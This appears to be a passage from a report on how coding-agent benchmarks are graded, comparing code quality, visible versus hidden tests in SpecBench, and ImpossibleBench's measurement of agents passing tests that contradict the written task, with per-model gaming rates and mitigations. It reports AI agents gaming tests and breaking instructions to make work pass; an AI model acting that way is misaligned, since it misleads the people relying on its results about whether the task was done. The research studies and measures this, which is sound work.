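Cheaper models sometimes, but not always, write code that is harder to extend. GPT-6 Sol at very high effort is the clearest example of a difference that test scores miss. It scored within a point of Astra on the core tests, but its code was more than twice as verbose, and a fifth of its lines were duplicates, compared with 2% of Astra's. GPT-5.4 Mini also wrote worse code than its larger counterpart. But Sonnet 4.6 wrote code of the same measured quality as Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra at medium effort on tests and quality while costing about a third less.

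It is also uncertain how much this matters. Erosion was almost uncorrelated with whether the next stage passed (−0.02) and only weakly correlated with that stage's cost (0.17). Line count predicted cost better (0.50). Maintainers may still object to code like this, but the benchmark results don't show that it causes later failures.

A stricter prompt can make the code cleaner but doesn't stop the decline. One prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut erosion by 34% to 58% on three OpenAI models. It also raised the cost and lowered the share of stages on which all old and new tests passed by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

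### Passing the visible tests without doing the task

An agent that can see the loop's own tests may also write code that satisfies them and little else. As the loop gets better at passing its tests, a pass may therefore become weaker evidence that the code works.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents received a specification and tests that checked each feature separately, and could run the tests as often as they liked. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification required all of this, so a correct program would pass both sets.

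Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models, as ranked by a general-knowledge exam, did substantially worse than the stronger ones on the hidden tests. This is direct evidence that a self-testing loop can make cheap and expensive models look equally capable when they aren't. Stronger models also had this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

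More rounds did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and on some runs it grew. In one run, the agent produced a working compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software discarded it for a later version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on a compiler task.

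Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too strong. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate cheating was rare. Most failures came from features that worked alone but not together, and weaker models had more of these failures.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, isolated deliberate gaming by making honest success impossible. They altered tests so that they contradicted the written task, as if a test for the bill-splitting function required the shares of $10.00 to add up to $9.99. They told the agents to follow the written task, so any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions. On repository tasks with one altered test, the rates were:

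| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

More capable models generally gamed the tests more, although Sonnet 3.7, the oldest Claude model tested, did so more than its successors. The rate was much lower on short programs, at 2.9% for GPT-5. These are 2025 models, and real tasks seldom contradict their own tests so plainly, so the figures show a tendency to game tests, but not how often it happens in ordinary work. On this measure, a pass from a stronger model deserves at least as much suspicion as one from a cheaper model. It is unknown how the cheap models of late 2026 compare.

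Letting agents resubmit after seeing failures raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate of gaming on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% on tasks whose tests contradicted each other, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero, but somewhat lowered legitimate performance.

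Hidden tests therefore make benchmarks fairly safe from this kind of gaming. A buyer who puts every acceptance test inside the loop is still exposed to it, and keeping some tests back would provide an independent check of whichever model did the work.

### The case for hidden tests

Defenders of hidden tests can reply that no other measure is as repeatable. Rerunning the agents on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* changed a model's overall score by less than 2 points either way. Human judgement is much less consistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected a third of the fixes that their projects had once merged. The tests in that study also rarely rejected valid fixes. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which this had happened.

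Much of the evidence against relying on pass rates also comes from hidden tests, though better ones. Tests that the grader runs carry more than 99% of the weight in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and *SpecBench* revealed the weaker models' failures by testing features together.

But a repeatable test can be wrong every time. The test that looks for `get_annotation` will always reject the same correct patch, so more runs only make the wrong score look more precise. Scores also depend more on the choice of tasks than on the luck of a single run. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the margin of error from task choice was 3.3 to 5.5 points, two to ten times the margin from rerunning the agents.

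Publishing a benchmark lets anyone rerun it, but its answers can then end up in the next model's training data. Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 of their tasks and kept 76 private, so outsiders can check the graders for only about a quarter of the tasks behind the 34.8-point gap.
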